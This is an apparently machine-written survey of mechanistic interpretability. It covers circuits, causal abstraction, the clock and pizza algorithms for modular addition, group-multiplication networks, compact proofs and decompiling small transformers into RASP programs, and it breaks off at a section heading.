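# Whether circuits in language models can be described as algorithms

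## Circuits, representations and algorithms: what the terms mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's output in terms of its internal parts. Much of the work is about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. The networks studied are mostly language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of a text.

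Anyone who has a language model's weights can print out every number in them, so calling the model a black box is only partly accurate. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about such a model, but that these facts do not make its behaviour intelligible. Researchers want an algorithm, meaning a procedure that a person could read, run and use to predict what the network will do. How often a circuit can be restated as an algorithm is an open question, and the answer may differ between circuits.

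In December 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, compared reverse engineering a transformer to turning a compiled binary back into "human-readable source code". The models they studied had at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, and lacked the MLP blocks that make up much of a real model. They called the missing blocks a major weakness and thought the full reverse engineering of realistic models was a very long way off. Nelson Elhage added on his blog, *Made of Bugs*, that the algorithms and names researchers extract should help people predict what a model does. Parts of the field have since turned to nearer goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing problems by how much they matter for making advanced AI go well, and calls that approach more promising.

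### Inside a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are strings of characters such as whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, which is a long list of numbers.

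That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a(i, l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and f(i, l) is the contribution of its MLP. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It does no computing of its own. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel, in which one layer leaves a result that a much later layer can pick up.

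Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a proportion to each token up to and including the current one, mixes what it reads from those tokens in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. Researchers can study where a head reads from separately from what it reads and how it writes it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

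The weights are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the vectors the model computes for each input. A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit in a circuit: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or one of the learned features described below.

The best-known small circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models, has two attention heads. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and a second "D" appears later. At "urs", an early head called the previous-token head has written into the residual stream that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", a later head called the induction head matches the current token against that information and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. Together, the heads find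 an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. This description is already a small algorithm, and it can't be inferred from the names of the two heads.

### Features, superposition and probes

A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about some quantity or concept. Researchers usually look for representations in the form of features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one concept. Rai and colleagues suggest features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" for the token "dog".

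Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes it hard to treat single neurons as features. The usual explanation has been superposition, which the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. For example, three feature directions can fit in a plane if they overlap somewhat, and the overlap does little harm as long as the three features seldom occur together. To recover these directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied this method to a language model.

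Researchers now disagree about how much superposition there is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for it. One much-cited neuron in an image model fired for foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed an arbitrary pairing. Cammarata found that it also fired for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face, and concluded that it detected pointed things. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is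 important but warns that the old and new percentages are not directly comparable. If Cammarata is right, researchers can describe more circuits in terms of individual neurons and rely less on trained dictionaries, though they would still have to find out what the neurons compute together.

The most common tool for finding a representation is a probe, a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a quantity off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. A powerful probe may also compute the quantity itself rather than read it off the activations. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) give the extreme example of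 a language model trained on top of a frozen image encoder to write captions. The language model is formally a probe of the encoder, yet nobody would credit the encoder with the ability to write captions.

Even a well-founded list of features doesn't explain how the network extracts them from the input or what later layers do with them. Circuits are meant to explain both, though some researchers argue that it is better to study representations than circuits.

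### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers have to intervene on a component to learn how it affects the network's output. Ablation means removing or overwriting the component's activations to see what changes. The crudest version replaces them with zeros, but this may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so its output goes wrong for reasons unrelated to what the component does. Replacing them with their average over many inputs is gentler but can fail in the same way. If the activations all lie on a circle, for example, their average is the centre, which no real input produces. Many researchers therefore use the component's activations from another real input.

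Activation patching turns this into a controlled experiment. Rai and colleagues describe it with two prompts, one asking for the capital of France and one for the capital of Italy. The researcher runs the model on both and saves all the activations, then runs the French prompt again with one component's activation replaced by the saved one from the Italian run. If "Paris" becomes less likely relative to "Rome", the component was helping to produce "Paris". This tests whether the behaviour needs the component. The reverse experiment inserts a single French activation into a run on the Italian prompt and measures how far it restores the answer "Paris", which tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Researchers usually measure the effect by the difference between the two answers' logits, because this cancels out anything that raises both equally.

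Researchers find a circuit by repeating this across a model, by hand or with a search program. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives the current formal definition, which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the direct causal paths between them. A circuit is a sparse part of that graph. It is faithful if the model still behaves the same way on the task when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. In practice, circuits are faithful to varying degrees, and the measured degree depends partly on the values the researcher substitutes for the ablated parts.

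### Why a list of components is not a procedure

A circuit of this kind can be perfectly faithful and still explain very little. For tasks such as addition and Boolean logic, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracts a separate circuit for each input in a set of 1,000, then defines the task's circuit as the components that recur in at least a chosen share of them. This is a sensible way to get a stable result, but the result is a set of components, with no variables or operations. Similarly, someone could remove a calculator's chips one at a time and learn exactly which ones it needs for multiplication without learning how it multiplies.

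*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. Much of the confusion about circuits comes from reporting the first step as if it were all three.

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. The computational level describes what problem the system solves, and why. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and results. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For addition, the problem is to find the sum of two numbers. One procedure adds column by column and carries, while another counts up from the larger number. Either procedure can be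 implemented with pencil marks or transistors. A list of attention heads belongs at the implementation level, and an accuracy score on a test of sums gives information only about the computational level, so neither identifies the algorithm, which lies between those levels.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that mixing up the levels causes much of the confusion over whether separately trained networks arrive at the same solution, since two networks can have different parts but follow the same procedure. Davies and Khakzar divide the middle level into the study of representations and the study of the operations performed on them. They also note that without some interpretation, one can only say that the network's vectors are its representations and that its forward pass, the whole chain of matrix multiplications, is its algorithm.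 This is true of every network, so it isn't useful for understanding any particular one.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The same program can run on different computer chips, but a network's weights are both the program and the machinery that runs it. So a network may not have a distinct algorithmic level to find.

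*Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) defines an algorithm as a finite graph of steps whose labels are operations on some kind of data, and distinguishes it from the programs that implement it. Seiller's example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One textbook version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. Another finds that remainder by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but a program that finds remainders in some other way implements only the remainder version. A single program therefore implements many algorithms, at different levels of detail. When two researchers give different algorithms for the same circuit, both may be right, with one algorithm more detailed than the other.

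An algorithmic description of a network or circuit specifies variables and ordered operations that can run in its place and match both its outputs and its internal steps. Many circuits may instead contain heuristics, which are less orderly. A heuristic is a simple rule that is right on some of the inputs and contributes to the answer together with other such rules. For addition, one heuristic might raise the score of every even number whenever both inputs are even. A large set of heuristics whose contributions are added up is still a procedure in the formal sense, but it is not what people meant when they spoke of source code.

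### Causal abstraction

Matching internal steps is the hard part of that definition, and the theory of causal abstraction makes it exact. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching internal state of the network.

The standard illustration comes from the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues. A network takes three digits a, b and c and returns their sum. The hypothesis is that it first computes s = a + b and then s + c, and that the value of s is in its activations at some location L. On the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm sets s to 3 and returns 6. On (4, 5, 6), it sets s to 9. If the algorithm is run on (1, 2, 3) again with s forced to be 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input.

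We then do the same to the network. We run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), overwrite L with the saved activations, and run the remaining layers. This is an interchange intervention, and the hypothesis predicts 12. If the network still returns 6, the activations at L make no difference to the answer. If it returns 15, L holds the total of all three digits.

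A result of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a network that adds the digits in a different order could give the same output. If the network adds b and c first and stores that sum at L, the swap inserts 11, the network adds a = 1, and the output is still 12. A network that starts with a + c also outputs 12. Using the saved activations from (4, 7, 9) distinguishes the three possibilities, since the output should be 14 under the hypothesis, 17 if the network starts with b + c, and 15 if it starts with a + c. The definition therefore requires agreement on every pair of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs, which is feasible to test for a toy network, but for a language model researchers have to test a sample.

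Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the algorithm abstracts the network exactly at 100%, and below that the percentage measures how good the approximation is. If every swap replaces an input's activations with its own, the measure equals ordinary accuracy, because nothing inside the network has changed. It tests more than ordinary accuracy only when the swapped activations come from a different input, because the algorithm then has to predict the output of a hybrid state that no single input would produce.

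In general, researchers must specify in advance how an algorithm matches a network. This specification, called an alignment, assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, maps the group's activations to the variable's values, and leaves out the remaining neurons. Geiger and colleagues (2023) use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, the alignment is exact. When they trained the same network on the task instead, they couldn't tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. They found an alignment only by searching for a suitable rotation of the activations, so that the variables corresponded to directions instead of separate groups of neurons. Such a search needs limits,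 because there are proofs that causal abstraction is too easy to satisfy when the choice of alignment is free enough.

The method has also partly worked on a harder problem. The 2021 paper used sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations, in which a tree-shaped logical procedure determines whether one sentence follows from the other. A classifier based on the language model BERT got 88% of the pairs right, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT model partly realised the structure of the logical procedure, but found no sign of it in the LSTM. Partial matches like this are typical, and they mean that the procedure describes the network fairly well on some inputs and incorrectly on others.

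### Five questions for any circuit

The question of whether a description of a circuit amounts to an algorithm divides into five smaller questions, and a description can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Does the description name variables and operations?
2. Can it be run in the network's place?
3. Does it predict what the network does on new inputs, including its errors?
4. Do its internal steps survive intervention?
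5. Is it much shorter than the weights?

A list of attention heads does not describe an algorithm, even if the circuit is faithful, because it names no operation. A description in words, such as "these heads compare the two numbers", may name an operation but still be too vague to run. Trying to run a description exposes any missing steps.

A network's errors are better evidence of how it adds than its correct answers are. Every correct method of addition gives the same answers, so correct answers cannot show which method the network uses. If the network gets certain sums wrong, a description that produces the same wrong answers has passed a test that any correct method would fail.

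Intervention helps rule out descriptions that give the right outputs through different steps from the model's. The three ways of adding a, b and c give the same output for every input, barring mistakes, so only swapping an intermediate value can distinguish them.

The length criterion rules out answers that are correct but worthless. A table of all 1,000 sums of three digits could replace the toy network, and the complete set of weight matrices could replace any network. Seiller concedes that the matrices formally count as an algorithm but denies that they are an informative one, since people should also be able to understand an algorithm and pass it on. He calls an algorithm succinct when its size is at most f(n), where n is the size of the program and f is some function that grows more slowly than n. A counting argument shows that most large programs have no such algorithm. There are 2^1000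 programs of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^501 descriptions of 500 bits or less, so with a fixed way of turning descriptions into programs, fewer than one program in 2^499 can have a description half its length.

That ratio applies to programs picked at random, whereas training a network favours weights that do well on highly regular data. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a short description exists, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given trained circuit has one.

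### Two senses of "where the information comes from"

Questions about representations often turn into questions about sources. For example, if a model's activations contain the name of a city, the question "Where did the name come from?" can mean two things.

When a model runs on a single input, everything in its activations is computed from the prompt's tokens and the weights, and one can ask how much each supplied. In the "Dursley" example, the answer "urs" was in the prompt, and the weights contributed only a rule for copying it. When a model completes "Barack" with "Obama", the answer is not in the prompt, so it must come from the weights. Elhage and colleagues trace completions like this to the simplest path in a transformer, which runs straight from the embedding to the output scores and bypasses every layer. Multiplying the two matrices on that path gives a table of which token tends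 to follow which, and the link from "Barack" to "Obama" is an entry in that table.

Origin in training concerns how the weights acquired that ability. The table links the two names because they appeared side by side many times in the model's training text. The copying rule must have a different origin, since it can work on the name Dursley even if the training text never mentions him. To learn the rule, the model needed text in which sequences repeat often enough for copying to improve its predictions.

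Origin within a run and origin in training also require different evidence. Researchers can study the first on a finished model by patching activations from one prompt into another. They can't use those experiments to find out which documents shaped the weights, because different training sets could in principle have produced the same weights. For that, they need to know the training data, and preferably to vary it and train again.

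## Modular addition: a network whose algorithm has been written out

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The sum of two numbers modulo 113 is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by 113, so 100 + 40 gives 27. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task and worked out from its weights how it gets the answer. Their description of the network's procedure fits in a few lines and comes close to a full algorithm. Researchers still disagree about how widely the description applies, even to networks trained on the same task.

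### The procedure

The network has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It takes the three tokens "a", "b" and "=" as input and outputs its answer at the "=" token.

Picture a dial with 113 marks. At frequency k, the number n sits at mark k × n, wrapping around as often as necessary. With k = 14, the number 100 sits at mark 44 and the number 40 at mark 108. Adding the marks gives 152, which wraps around to 39, and mark 39 is where the number 27 sits. Adding positions on the dial therefore adds the numbers. The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of its angle, and it uses several dials at once. Writing w for 2πk/113, the steps are:

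1. The embedding table turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few values of k.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This takes no further multiplication of activations, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights.
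4. The score for c is a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over the values of k.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, which is 27 for 100 + 40. But at any single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, the answers 19 and 35 sit at marks 40 and 38, right beside the mark for 27, and both score about 0.998, so a little noise in the network could change the result. At k = 35, the same two answers lie almost opposite 27 on the dial and score −0.990. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, 27 would score 5 in total, while 19 and 35 would each score about 1.4.

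Step 2 is the hard step for a transformer because it requires multiplication, and most of a transformer's operations are additions. But an attention head can multiply, because it scales what it reads from a token by the proportion of its attention it gives that token. In two of the four heads, this proportion rises and falls as a wave in a and b, and the head reads out a wave of the same frequency, so its output contains the products the formula needs. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings. In the MLP, 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a combination of such products at a single frequency.

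### The evidence

A table with 113 entries can be written as a mix of waves at 56 frequencies. The embedding table has appreciable weight at only six of these, and the later parts of the network use five of the six. There would be no reason to expect so few frequencies if the network didn't use waves. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores is almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along those directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), where w is the corresponding frequency, explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

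The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 possible sums, or about 1.4 million numbers. A formula with five fitted coefficients, one per frequency, explains 95% of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the formula can replace the network's output, and the 5% it doesn't explain seems to be noise.

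Ablation results were consistent with this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

The description does well on most of the five questions asked of any circuit. It names variables and operations, its formulas can replace parts of the network, and it is short, with only a handful of frequencies and coefficients compared with the network's more than 225,000 weights. However, it is hard to test on errors because the trained network makes almost none.

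### How training produced the circuit

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but failed on most of the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose sharply. This delayed jump is called grokking.

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it before the jump in accuracy, and they found the circuit in place well before then. They tracked the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and the loss on the training sums with those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training sums, and removing the five frequencies made no difference. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it depended on them increasingly, although its test loss stayed flat. After that, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised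 answers and the test loss dropped.

Because the task is so small, the researchers could vary the training to see which conditions produced the circuit. When trained on 60% or more of the sums, the network generalised immediately. When trained on 10% or 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 passes. It never generalised without weight decay or some other regularisation. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same procedure, but each used its own three or four frequencies. How training produces the procedure is therefore fairly well understood, but the choice of frequencies seems to be an accident of the starting weights.

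### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and found that a modest change to the network produces a different one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention learned the clock. They then fixed the attention so that every token always got the same weight, which meant the heads could no longer multiply. A new network trained this way still learned to add perfectly, using a procedure they called the pizza.

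The pizza also starts by placing a and b on a dial, but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in. That takes absolute values and no products. Absolute values are easy for an MLP with ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score for answer c is

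|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. If a and b lie opposite each other on the dial, their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross, and the factor is zero. For example, on a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have the same midpoint but different sums.

This weakness let Zhong and colleagues tell the procedures apart by their errors. They damaged each network by keeping only one dial in its embeddings. The pizza network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. The damaged clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the damaged pizza network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The weakness does little harm in an undamaged pizza network because numbers that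 are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on the others.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks may combine the two. These results complicate the finding by Nanda and colleagues that all their successful networks trained with weight decay used some version of the clock. In one of Nanda and colleagues' extra runs, the clock formula explained only 64% of the variance in the scores, so their checks may have been too loose to rule out the pizza algorithm.

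Many networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had embeddings that formed clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the rest may use less tidy versions of the clock or pizza algorithm. Others had embeddings arranged along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future study.

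In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number is 10. Since 113 is prime, it can't be factored this way, but the dials do something similar. At frequency 14, the numbers closest to 27 are 19 and 35, followed by 11 and 43. At frequency 35, they are 69 and 98, followed by 56 and 111. A group of neurons that responds to one of these neighbourhoods narrows down the answer, and 27 is the only number in both.

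The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs for a safe margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve for both prime and composite moduli. In networks of one to four layers, the researchers could also replace the first-layer neurons with simple sine waves, usually without reducing accuracy. They don't know why the simplest networks, which have one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, use every available frequency instead.

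The relationship resembles the one between the two versions of Euclid's method. The clock and the pizza both implement the abstract algorithm, which is less detailed than either. It also predicts less, since someone who knew only the abstract algorithm could not say which sums a damaged pizza network would get wrong.

### Networks that multiply group elements

Addition modulo 113 is a group, roughly a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into another, where every combination can be undone. Another group consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects, combined by doing one reordering after another. Two teams trained the same kind of small network on this second group and reported different algorithms.

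*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the clock by replacing positions on a dial with matrices. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the elements. (This is a different sense of the word from a pattern in a network's activations.) A representation is irreducible if it can't be broken down into smaller ones. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. Each candidate's score is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of the final matrix, which is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the clock.

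In the main network, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Deleting the product matrix of the larger one from the neurons' activity raised the loss from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. The representations a network learned varied with its random starting weights.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from one trivial case where the matrices are the numbers 1 and −1. In their account, the network finds the answer by ruling out cosets, which are equal-sized classes that a group divides into. The simplest division is into even and odd reorderings, which take an even or odd number of swaps to produce. One neuron receives +1 if the left input is even and −1 if it is odd, plus −1 if the right input is even and +1 if it is odd. When both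 inputs are of the same kind, the contributions cancel and the neuron stays inactive. It is active only when the left input is even and the right one is odd, in which case the result must be odd. Other neurons do this with finer classes, such as all the reorderings that send object 1 to place 5.

Removing every neuron that did not respond to cosets left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. For instance, the scores resemble the sums of diagonals because both vary with how many cosets the true answer and the candidate share.

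Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams' observations were correct. The neurons belong to single irreducible representations and also respond to cosets. A small set of vectors, which the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves, connects the two facts. For the representation that the networks learn most often, there are five such vectors, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 5 × 5 ordered pairs. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks seldom learn another representation whose matrices are the same size. The vectors explain this, because that representation needs at least ten of them, and so at least 100 neurons.

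Wu and colleagues also criticised how the earlier accounts had been tested. Chughtai and colleagues never explained how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication, and many sets of weights would fit the coset account yet fail at the task. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that they knew could not work as the coset account describes, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing an intervention may therefore be weak evidence for an explanation, though failing one still counts against it.

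These disagreements arose in nearly ideal conditions. The researchers knew exactly what the task was, could run every possible input, and had a branch of mathematics that made the weights look simple. The networks were small enough to train hundreds of them. Even similar problems are harder. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some operations in modular arithmetic have no known analytical algorithm to compare a network with. Large language models offer none of these advantages, though some also show traces of trigonometric addition.

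### From a description to a guarantee

If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test. A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The explanation is good if the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy and the program needs far less computation than checking every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this test measures accuracy and simplicity together, and that it works however the explanation was obtained.

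Their test case was a transformer with one attention head that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head does this by paying about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, and copying what it attends to. The 151 networks they trained were right 99.92% of the time on average. Proving this by brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network. A proof that treats the network's internal paths separately takes about 2²⁵, about four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. A shorter proof that relies on more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ but guarantees only 70.2%.

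The guarantee weakens because no explanation covers everything in the weights. A proof has to assume that the errors at every stage combine in the most damaging way possible, even though the unexplained part of the weights looks like small, harmless noise. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle, and it is likely to be worse in networks with more layers.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the problem is symmetric, a single run of this network is enough to measure the margin by which its correct answers outscore the wrong ones. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must answer correctly.

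This guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time brute force took, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks. Many of the networks it failed on departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as missing some of the pairs of vectors, so the proofs had exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding. A proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, but this doesn't refute the coset account, since Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of it into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

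Describing the algorithm of a modular addition network can also yield a guarantee about the network's error. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues (2024) interpreted the ReLU neurons in these networks as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many thin slices. This interpretation explains how the neurons turn their inputs into the waves that the formula requires, and Yip and colleagues used it to calculate bounds on the network's error in linear time.

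## Small networks turned into programs

Nanda and colleagues described the modular addition network's procedure using trigonometry. Other researchers have restated small networks as computer programs, which anyone can run alongside the network to see where their outputs differ. How much a match proves depends on where the network's weights came from. There is certainly a program to recover if someone wrote the weights to carry one out, but there may not be one if the weights came from training.

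### A programming language that resembles attention

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" scores pairs of positions in a text, as an attention head does. "Aggregate" uses those scores to average a value over the positions. Elementwise operations change the value at one position at a time, as an MLP does. A short program can find the most common character in a string. It averages the tokens over the whole string to get each character's share, then uses the shares as scores for the answer. In "abbcb" the shares of a, b and c are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the program answers b.

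A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) used it to compile a large set of programs, then trained a model to recover each program from its weights. The model reproduced the program exactly in more than 30% of the test cases, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. But Tracr lays weights out in a simple, regular form, and nothing in ordinary training favors that form.

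### Programs extracted from trained transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, studied small transformers they had trained in the usual way. Their method first rewrites the entire transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP. The program has a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers, expressed in terms of tokens or positions so that a person can read it. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the transformer.

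An exact translation is no easier to understand than the weights. For the most-common-character task, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines. After translating, the method therefore deletes whatever makes little difference to the output and, where it can, replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "the same token" or "the position before". This shrank both programs to three lines, and the two short programs were equivalent.

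Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network, at every position that training scored, on at least 90% of inputs. Several of the programs are easy to follow:

- To copy a string in which no token repeats, the program follows the same steps as the induction circuit in the "Dursley" example. The method found this automatically.
- To sort a list of numbers, the program looks at the numbers larger than the current one and favours the smallest of them. If there are none, it ends the list.
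- To check brackets nested up to four deep, the program averages over all the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts the text. The marker occurs only once, so its share serves as a unit for counting. Another opening bracket is legal if the share of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share.

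Unlike most circuits, these programs work for inputs of any length the model can handle. In a circuit for the copying task, the final prediction would have to connect to every earlier position, because the matching token could be anywhere. The program describes all those connections in one line.

The researchers trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They could decompile only networks that generalized to the longer inputs. They succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) on which at least one network generalized. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that failed on longer inputs rely on heuristics, for which no short program exists.

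That is plausible, but a failed decompilation is weak evidence for it. The method worked on bracket languages with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 and failed at depth 3, because the substitute for layer normalisation didn't work there. It is unlikely that only the depth-3 network had no program. The matching criterion also covers only outputs, so a shortened program could in principle reach the right predictions by steps the network doesn't take.

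### A transformer that tries every assignment

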